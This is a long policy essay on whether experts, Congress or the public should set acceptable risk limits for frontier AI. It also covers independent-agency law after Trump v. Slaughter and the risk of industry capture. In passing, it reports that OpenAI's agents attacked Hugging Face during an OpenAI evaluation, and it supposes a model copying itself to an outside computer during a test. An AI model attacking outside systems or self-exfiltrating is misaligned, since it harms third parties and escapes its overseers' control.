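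The first two premises show only that politicians need expert advice. A president can listen to a scientist without letting the scientist decide, so the case for expert rule depends on the other two premises.

Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, distinguishes responsiveness, which means doing what voters want, from responsibility, which means making good decisions that take account of long-term effects. Critics accuse political parties of neglecting responsibility in pursuit of short-term electoral gains. Parties have a strong temptation to do this with AI, because a president who allows a risky model may enjoy faster economic growth at once, while any disaster may happen under a successor. Delaying the model would mean losing that growth and getting little credit for avoiding a disaster.

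Central banks are the usual example of a believable promise. Chatham House treats handing monetary policy to them as the clearest case of how technocratic government has spread over the past 40 years. A politician who promises low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. If businesses and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and inflation rises even if the politician meant to keep the promise. People have more reason to believe a central banker who doesn't face voters. Similarly, AI developers might take safety tests more seriously if they didn't expect a president to overrule the results whenever a model was valuable enough.

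But the Federal Reserve has goals that Congress wrote into law, and statisticians publish inflation figures every month, whereas frontier AI has no agreed goal or comparable measure. Without these, it is also harder to hold experts to account. In what Caramani calls the trustee model, voters let representatives use their own judgement and evaluate them later by the results. An agency that takes too many chances with a rare catastrophe could look successful for years, and voters would discover the mistake only when it was too late to correct.

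### Why the acceptable level of risk is a question of values

Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a hypothetical model would save 200 lives through faster drug discovery but create a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 100,000 people. The pandemic risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, so the release would save a net 100 lives on average.

Someone could accept all of this and still oppose the release. Most of the pandemic's victims would never have agreed to the risk, and a society may find it harder to recover from one huge disaster than from the same number of separate deaths. Knowing more about machine learning would not settle this disagreement.

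The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk begins her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021) with a case in which officials took the choice of how much risk to accept away from the public. In early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian town of L'Aquila for three months. Officials met with seismologists, who thought a major earthquake was unlikely but could not rule one out. A civil protection official then told the press that the scientific community saw "no danger". Days later an earthquake killed 309 people, some of whom had reportedly stayed in town because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted seven people, including six scientists, of manslaughter, but an appeals court later cleared the scientists.

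Scientists could not have predicted the earthquake, but residents needed an honest account of the uncertainty so that cautious people could leave and others could stay. A regulator that declared an AI model "safe" without explaining how little its tests could rule out would make a similar mistake. The case for deciding collectively is even stronger with AI, because people cannot avoid a pandemic or a large cyberattack by leaving town.

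In *Politics and expertise*, an article based on her book, Pamuk (2022) argues that people who will bear the risks of dangerous research "must have a say in the decision". She proposes letting the public withdraw government money from some high-risk research. That would do little about frontier AI, since private investors pay for most of it, but her principle still applies.

### Would the public accept expert rule?

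Decisions by unelected experts can also cause a backlash. In her book, Pamuk describes a cycle in which people deny scientific findings, others respond by appealing to the authority of scientists, and the resulting resentment leads to more denial. *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that scientists could rebuild trust by being more open about uncertainty and judgement, and by accepting that policy decisions belong to politics.

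But the public isn't hostile to experts in general. More than half of Americans thought that having unelected experts make decisions was a fairly or very good system, according to LSE's *Independent experts in politics* (2016). This figure predates the pandemic, which made American attitudes to scientists more partisan.

*People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) found that about 12% of citizens in nine European democracies had a fully technocratic outlook, which combines faith in expertise with elitism and a dislike of ordinary politics. Even citizens with populist attitudes wanted more expertise in government. An expert AI agency might therefore win over some populists if they trusted whoever chose the experts.

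According to Caramani, technocrats and populists also both tend to assume that society has a single general interest, which experts can find by reasoning or a leader can find in the will of the people. But a patient waiting for a new drug and a translator about to lose her job may want different things from AI policy. Political parties exist partly to bargain over such conflicts, and neither expert rule nor populism leaves much room for this.

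### Can experts stick to the facts?

The traditional solution is for scientists to supply the facts and politicians to choose the goals. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk argues that advisers can't fully separate the two without becoming less useful. Scientists never have complete proof, so they must judge when the evidence is strong enough to act on, and that depends on which mistake would be worse.

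She gives the example of swine flu. In February 1976, a small outbreak at an American army base killed one soldier. Government advisers first recommended making a vaccine but not giving it to people. The director of the Centers for Disease Control then phoned them to ask whether they would oppose vaccinating the whole country within three months, and none did. About 40 million people received the vaccine. No pandemic came, and the vaccine turned out to increase the risk of a rare nervous system disease.

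British advisers made the opposite mistake in early 2020. They did not seriously consider a lockdown, partly because they thought the public would not accept one. They were guessing about politics, where epidemiologists have no special authority.

An AI expert has to make the same kind of judgement when asked whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. More models will reach the market if the expert demands strong evidence that a model could help than if the expert demands strong evidence that it couldn't.

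According to Pamuk, the philosopher Gregor Betz responds that scientists can avoid choosing between these mistakes by reporting their uncertainty carefully enough. Pamuk objects that cautious reports tend to leave out possibilities with weak evidence, even though a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than anything else in a decision. If a report omitted loss of control because the evidence was thin, politicians could not decide how much that possibility mattered to them.

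### Is there an expert view to follow?

Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, by enough to change which policy would be sensible. The best-known predicted dates also refer to different things.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

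- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

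OpenAI, by contrast, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 22 years before the experts' median date for AGI. This is a target rather than a forecast, and a company seeking investors has reason to set an ambitious one. The milestones also differ, since a system could do excellent AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer at legal work. But the gap would be hard to explain if automated researchers could quickly teach AI systems every other job, and much of the disagreement is about whether they could.

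*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts another milestone, the point when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's forecasts moved slightly earlier during 2026.

Average forecasts hide much of the disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were also far more modest than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

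Survey wording also affects expert forecasts. Critics found that one question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* required panellists to predict what other panellists would think rather than what would happen, and the institute revised its account of the results. In a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, two similar-sounding questions produced very different answers. The researchers saw an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116, 69 years later.

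### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations took time to adapt. They reject the idea that AI is about to escape society's control, and would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents than restrict who can build powerful models.

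*The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) places them among the "skeptics", one of three camps described by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. The "accelerationists", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, want minimal oversight. The "safetyists", such as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, fear catastrophe and want licences for frontier models and audits before release. All three camps include people with technical knowledge, so a president could "follow the experts" and still choose almost any AI policy.

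Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the safetyists partly over whether AI can be used dangerously before it is widely adopted. A hospital may take years to change how its doctors work, but a hacker can use a new model the day it comes out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting them. Slow adoption may therefore give society time to deal with job losses but offer little protection against cyberattacks.

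The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official scientific consensus. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote its second edition, published in February 2026. They agree that AI capabilities have improved quickly and that existing safety tests and safeguards have serious gaps, but note that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

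This limited agreement is enough to justify some policies, such as paying for better tests or requiring developers to report accidents. But Congress cannot determine from it how large a chance of catastrophe would justify stopping a model.

Experts also seem to view AI more favourably than the public does. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Experts may know more, but many also enjoy the technology or make a living from it. If they set the limit alone, they might accept more risk than the public would.

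### How good have expert forecasts been?

Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The domain experts had given this an 8.6% probability, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

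The 2026 panel had a similar experience. It predicted the length of the longest software task that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had reached the range forecast for the end of the year more than seven months early.

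Earlier experts made the opposite mistake of expecting AI to progress too quickly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ many of them.

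Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion and incentives to persuade each other did little to close the gap. If Congress had set a limit of 1%, the two groups would have disagreed about whether the risk exceeded it.

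Experts' poor forecasts weaken the case for letting experts decide, but don't show that politicians would predict any better. Poor forecasts are a reason to choose policies that would work whether AI progress is fast or slow and that are easy to revise.

### What populists on the right and left want

Populists believe government should follow the will of ordinary people, and on AI they tend to see technology companies as an elite imposing risks without consent. Senator Josh Hawley told conservatives in a September 2025 speech that Americanism could not coexist with the "transhumanist revolution", meaning the effort to transcend human limits through technology. Steve Bannon predicts a superintelligence "far more intelligent, far more creative, far more powerful than human beings", UnHerd reported in April 2025. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson went further, saying, "If it's bad for people we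 should strangle it in its crib."

UnHerd divides the populist right into religious traditionalists, who object to building "machine gods", and workers who remember what globalisation did to manufacturing towns. On the left, Bernie Sanders focuses more on wealth and jobs. He has proposed a "robot tax" to share the gains from automation with workers who lose their jobs, and argues that halting new data centres would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

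Sanders's phrase sums up what the two sides share. Bannon and Sanders disagree about religion, immigration and most economic questions, but both think companies have moved faster than the public can consent. That objection doesn't depend on any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Critics reply that public anger is a poor guide to the details of policy. A halt to data centres would slow medical research as well as dangerous models, and some construction would move abroad. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire argues that neither a "draconian pause" nor almost no federal regulation is politically sustainable. He thinks that the longer politicians wait, the more likely they are to respond to a crisis with hasty rules that damage the industry without protecting the public. This is a reason to take public concern seriously before a crisis.

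Populists can also point out that public pressure has sometimes succeeded where expert advice did not. The nine expert forums the Senate held in 2023 led to no law on frontier AI. In 2025, Bannon helped mobilise opposition to the proposed ban on state AI laws by calling it a giveaway to Silicon Valley, and the Senate removed it. State officials and child safety groups also fought the ban, so he deserves only part of the credit.

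In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Over the next four years, the government created new ways for seriously ill patients to get them. Many of the activists had taught themselves the science, which made them harder for officials to dismiss.

Public pressure is good at making politicians act, but it doesn't ensure that they fix the right problem. In 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was struggling in Congress until newspapers reported that thalidomide, which caused birth defects, had nearly reached the American market. Public alarm then helped pass the bill within months, although its costliest requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with preventing birth defects.

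### Splitting the decision between legislators and experts

Congress and experts could divide the work so that elected politicians make the value judgements without having to evaluate models. Congress would define the harm and set the highest acceptable probability of it. Experts would then estimate whether a given model exceeds that limit.

*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* proposes that scientists state society's goals as separate premises in their advice. An adviser would say, "If Congress wants the risk below this level, the model needs stronger safeguards." A politician could then reject the goal without attacking the science.

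Here is how it might work, again with invented numbers. Congress decides that no model may create more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Experts break the risk into three parts:

1. Intelligence analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will try to use the model for such an attack.
2. Testers find that one attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards.
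3. Biologists estimate that one in 1,000 of the groups that get past the safeguards will carry out an attack that would have failed without the model.

Multiplying the three gives a yearly risk of one in 5,000, which is twice the limit. If the developer improved its safeguards so that only one attempt in 200 succeeded, the risk would fall to one in 10,000 and the model would barely pass.

American regulators already use limits like this. The FAA requires a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Congress did not choose that number. It usually writes broad phrases into law, such as the "adequate protection" that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure, and leaves the agency to decide what they mean. So even in established fields, experts make much of the value judgment about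 how much risk to accept.

Congress set a limit itself in 1958, when it banned any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Laboratories later learned to detect much smaller traces of chemicals, and the ban began to cover risks that most scientists considered trivial. For pesticide residues, Congress replaced the ban in 1996 with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The episode suggests legislators can set a limit but need to revisit it as measurement improves.

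The FRONTIER Act would let its private verifiers largely decide how much risk to accept, because it sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe. Congress could fix this by setting a limit, or by telling verifiers how much weight to give a catastrophe.

California used a looser version of the division, in which experts proposed ideas and elected officials made the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to study alternatives. Their recommendations shaped SB 53, which legislators passed and he signed in 2025. Tran notes that Anthropic endorsed it and that Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 as more technically realistic. But SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

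### What if nobody can measure the risk?

The three numbers in the example are not equally reliable. Testers could measure how often people get past the safeguards by making many attempts themselves. About 600 independent attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 200. But no ethical experiment can measure how often a group with the model's help would complete a deadly attack. The table shows what happens when experts disagree only about that number, after the developer has improved its safeguards.

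| Share of groups past the safeguards whose attack succeeds because of the model | Yearly risk of an attack | Within Congress's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes, just |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | No |

Whoever chooses which risk estimate to use decides whether the developer can release the model. Congress would therefore need to set a burden of proof as well as a limit. It could require the developer to show that even a pessimistic estimate meets the limit, or require the government to show that the central estimate exceeds it. This choice could matter more than the limit itself, and it is political because it determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty.

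Experts don't agree on which steps' probabilities to multiply when estimating the risk of loss of control. Legislators could instead base rules on what testers can observe. For example, they could require stronger security if a model copies itself to an outside computer during a test. This would give developers a clear rule, but experts would still have to guess how closely that ability is related to a catastrophe.

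Another option is to let the public hear experts argue. In the 1960s and 1970s the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court", where scientists on opposing sides would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist judges. President Gerald Ford and 28 scientific organisations supported the idea. In *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"*, an account of her book, Pamuk (2022) keeps the cross-examination but replaces the judges with a jury of citizens, who would consider facts and values together. In a case about a frontier model, the developer's scientists would have to defend their risk estimates against critics who understood them. But much of the evidence might be secret or dangerous to publish, so a public hearing could cover only part of it.

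Citizens' assemblies are a milder version of the same idea. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time to question experts and ask them for recommendations. In Britain, 11 people followed the events around the 2023 AI safety summit, and their recommendations included continued public involvement in AI policy. In Belgium, 60 people met over three weekends in 2024 and wrote a set of principles for the government. The participants showed that people without technical training can discuss AI sensibly after learning about it for a few days, but their recommendations were broad and not binding.

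In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI system should follow. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. The answers directly affected how the model behaved, but Anthropic chose the question and kept control of the model.

None of these groups set a limit on catastrophic risk. An assembly could help Congress more if it considered a narrower question, such as how long it would be worth delaying a useful medical model to halve a small chance of a pandemic. Experts could explain the consequences of each answer, but Congress would still have to vote on the limit and the burden of proof.

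## Can an expert AI agency be protected from politics and from industry?

Congress can probably no longer stop a president from dismissing the leaders of a federal AI regulator. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire the heads of agencies that enforce the law against companies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Congress still has weaker ways to limit a president's influence. An agency's independence from AI companies depends less on constitutional law than on salaries, access to models and who pays the auditors.

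### How independent agencies lost their legal protection

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt claimed none of these. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so its members did not use the president's power and did not have to answer to him.

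Dozens of commissions gained similar protection. Their members usually serve long, overlapping terms, and the law often limits how many can belong to one party.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was "inconsistent" with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove officials who use it on his behalf. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. An agency that licensed AI developers, fined them or suspended their models would almost certainly use it too.

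Roberts also argued that having one person in charge is more democratic because voters know whom to blame. He wrote that shielding officials from the president "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance", since they often become more dependent on Congress instead.

The argument about blame is strongest when voters see the results of a decision before the next election. A president who let a dangerous model onto the market might have left office before it did any harm, and a second-term president can't run again. Roberts's point about Congress is harder to dismiss. Legislators control an agency's budget, and AI companies lobby them heavily, so independence from the president would not mean independence from politics.

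Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution doesn't mention the removal of officials and that independent agencies date to 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that she expected the ruling to cause "chaos" in lower courts and agencies. The decision formally covers only the FTC, but it probably also ends legal protections for nuclear regulators such as the commissioner Trump dismissed in 2025.

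### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Supreme Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations, which she denies, that she lied on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. They held that a president needs a substantial reason to remove a governor and must first explain the evidence and let the governor respond.

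The majority relied on history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that were largely free of presidential control, and the justices saw the Fed as their successor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far, and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when other agencies claim protection. An AI regulator has no obvious one. Its supporters could argue that political interference with frontier AI would be as dangerous as interference with interest rates, but that may not persuade a court that relies mainly on history.

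Even the Fed's protection has limits. In October 2026 Trump set up a committee of three officials to investigate Cook again. The committee postponed its first hearing and scheduled a closed one for December 14, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook refused to attend and that her lawyer said the committee appeared to be "a façade" for a decision already made. The law has kept her in office for more than a year, but she has spent that time in litigation. Good candidates may turn down a regulatory job if they expect the same treatment.

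Legally protecting a board's other members from removal can also limit what a president gains by choosing its chairman. Trump wanted lower interest rates and appointed Kevin Warsh to lead the Fed, yet the Fed raised rates in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Warsh has only one vote on the committee that sets rates. If the members of an AI board lacked legal protection, a president could replace those who outvoted his chairman.

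### What can Congress still do?

Congress can require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders. The FRONTIER Act doesn't do this for the under secretary who would license AI auditors, so adding that requirement would be an easy improvement. But confirmation gives senators influence only before an official takes office, and presidents can often fill a vacancy with an acting official for months.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests voting rules. Suppose an AI board had five members, with no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act. The president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. But the president could fire the two minority members and leave their seats empty, and the board would then have too few members to act.

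Something similar happened to the Federal Election Commission, which has six seats and needs four votes to act. In 2025, a dismissal and departures left it with fewer than four members, so it could no longer vote on enforcement cases.

The danger of a paralysed AI board would depend on what the law allows while the board cannot act. If developers needed approval before releasing a model, paralysis would keep new models off the market, and companies would press the president to fill the seats. If the board could only suspend models already in use, paralysis would leave dangerous ones available. Congress could therefore protect a safety rule by writing it so that inaction hurts the people who want to weaken it. But a president could then also block useful models by refusing to appoint anyone.

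Congress could also try to protect less senior officials from dismissal. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can limit the dismissal of "inferior officers", who work under an agency head. In earlier cases, the Court accepted such limits for officials with narrow duties and no role in making policy. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would write rules for a whole industry, so the Court would probably reject protection for that job. It would be more likely to accept protection for a chief scientist who only tested models and published the results.

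Ordinary government scientists have civil service protections, but the future of those protections is also uncertain. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to make it easier to dismiss career staff who influence policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may raise new questions about those protections.

Congress could also create a body that investigates but does not enforce the law. In *Slaughter*, Roberts distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may count as helping Congress. He did not say exactly where the boundary lies.

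### Who decides what a technical law means?

From 1984 to 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. This practice, known as *Chevron* deference, let agencies apply old laws to new technology. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan said Congress would leave gaps in laws on subjects such as AI, because it could hardly see a week ahead.

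Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to define a term. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the under secretary would set criteria for when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification". A judge would probably respect those criteria if they were reasonable and stayed within the law.

The bill's strongest power is less secure. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. Suppose the commerce secretary suspended a model that could help terrorists make a weapon within six months. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would have good reason to go to court, and a judge would have to decide whether a danger six months away is "impending". Congress could prevent some of these disputes by defining the word or explicitly letting the secretary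 define it.

Judges still give considerable weight to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a model can find flaws in a power grid's software, so a regulator with good tests would be in a stronger position in court. But the judge decides whether that ability meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because that is a legal question.

A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), took a more cautious approach. It would have required the commerce secretary to recommend changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, based on the dangers that models posed, and Congress would have had to adopt each change. This process would hold up in court but would be slow, since Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier safety.

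*Loper Bright* can also protect experts from a president. In *Cook*, the Court cited it when rejecting Trump's claim that he alone could decide what counts as "cause" for dismissal.

### How has independence worked in practice?

The best evidence for independent agencies comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries using data from 1955 to 1988, scoring each central bank's independence from 1 to 4. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which scored lowest. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

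Later research made the link between central bank independence and low inflation look weaker. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation could explain both. In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence had little effect on inflation after they accounted for other differences between countries. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that in developing countries, frequent changes of central bank governor predicted inflation but legal independence did not.

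Turkey shows what can happen when a leader ignores a central bank's independence. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021 and pushed for low interest rates. Official annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. The pandemic and high energy prices also contributed, but few countries had inflation anywhere near that high.

If Posen is right, an AI regulator would need powerful supporters as well as legal protection. Banks and savers lose money when inflation is high, so they have a reason to defend the Fed. People who might die in a future AI catastrophe can't organise in the same way, because they don't know in advance that they will be the victims. Insurers, cybersecurity companies and licensed auditors could defend the regulator instead, although each would have its own interests.

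Independence did not produce stable policy on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which presidents had long treated as independent, adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. Each vote was three to two, with the president's party in the majority, and between votes the commission's membership had changed much more than the technology.

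Courts had largely accepted both the 2015 rules and the repeal because they deferred to the FCC. In January 2025 a federal appeals court used *Loper Bright* to strike down the restored rules. The end of deference may make policy more stable, since a new majority can't freely reinterpret an old law. But an AI law needs some flexibility, and a court's interpretation could remain in force long after the technology has changed.

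Expert advisers can be even easier to remove than commissioners. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive, and its recommendations affect what insurers must cover. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. Several of the replacements he chose had also criticised vaccines. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

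Kennedy justified the dismissals by saying that the old members had conflicts of interest with drug companies, but a study in *JAMA* that year found that conflicts on the committee had fallen to historically low levels. Politicians could likewise use the fear of capture by industry to justify more political control over an AI agency that employed former OpenAI or Anthropic researchers. This is one reason for such an agency to have strict conflict-of-interest rules from the start.

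Medical groups sued, and several states began relying on other expert advice. States could also help replace federal AI expertise, but that would be harder. Vaccine researchers publish much of their evidence, but a state can examine an unreleased AI model only if the developer cooperates or a law requires access.

### How could AI companies capture their regulator?

Most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier.

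Lower pay makes it harder for government to catch up. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, while an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn more than $1 million, including shares. Congress lets the Fed and some other financial regulators pay more than most agencies, and it could do the same for AI specialists. They would still earn less than in industry, but some would accept that for work they consider important.

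A regulator that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests. CAISI, for example, tests models under agreements that developers can end. That doesn't show that CAISI has softened any findings. But a legal right to examine models would remove the incentive to do so, and it would cost much less than matching the companies' salaries.

People also move between government and AI companies. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before leading safety research at the US AI Safety Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. These moves don't prove that either favoured a company. An agency that refused to hire anyone from industry would lose many of the people best able to find a model's flaws.

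Research on this "revolving door" is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had generally been tougher in their enforcement cases, perhaps because winning showed their skill. An AI tester might likewise impress a future employer by finding serious problems, but would have less reason to try if companies preferred to hire friendly regulators.

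The government could make senior officials wait a year or two before working for a company they had regulated. A longer ban would do more to prevent favours, but would also discourage researchers from joining the agency, since AI changes a lot in two years.

Companies can influence policy without hiring anyone from the regulator. UnHerd reported that large technology companies spent $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and had one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. It argues that they also gain power by being available as "experts" when officials need advice. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted 648 organisations lobbying on AI that year, up from 458 in 2023.

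These figures measure effort but not whether it succeeded. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping the issues that officials consider), and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviews show what people close to AI policy worry about, but not how often companies get their way.

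The clearest recent allegations concern political leaders rather than technical staff. Lau and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions, but they have not reported any findings.

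If Nvidia did receive favourable treatment, better technical experts alone would not have prevented it. An official whom the president can fire is vulnerable to any company that has the president's support, and Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive. So protecting a regulator from politicians can also help protect it from industry.

### Do safety rules protect big AI companies?

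Some critics think AI companies want regulation because it will hurt their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Trump made a related point after AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

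Research on other technology laws gives the concern some support. After Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half, according to Rebecca Janßen and colleagues. Large companies can more easily afford many fixed costs, such as hiring lawyers.

But that law covered almost any business handling personal data. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verification only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill could still hurt a new competitor as it approached these thresholds, but it would impose the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

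Licensing every powerful model would be more likely to protect incumbents, because they could influence the tests and withstand long delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Looking at who would bear a law's costs is more useful than guessing the motives of the companies that support it.

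The Herald Journal's 2023 opinion article *How can Congress regulate AI?* warned that technology companies could gain undue influence over a new AI agency, and favoured accountability laws instead. Someone would still have to enforce those laws. If an existing agency with no AI specialists enforced them, the companies might have even more influence over how it understood the technology.

### Which design would be hardest to control?

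| Design | Who chooses its leaders? | Who pays? | Who could block a model? | What could a hostile president do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI written into law | Commerce secretary | Congress | Nobody | Replace its director and change its priorities |
| New licensing agency | President, with Senate approval | Congress, licence fees or both | The agency | Fire its leaders, approve everything or punish critics |
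| AI accident board | President, with Senate approval | Congress | Nobody | Leave seats empty and try to fire members |
| Independent verification organisations | Each organisation; Commerce grants licences | Developers | Commerce secretary, after a referral | License nobody or ignore warnings |
| Technology office in Congress | Congressional leaders | Congress | Nobody | Withhold information |
| Joint committee of Congress | Party leaders in each chamber | Congress | Nobody, except by passing a law | Veto its bills and resist subpoenas |

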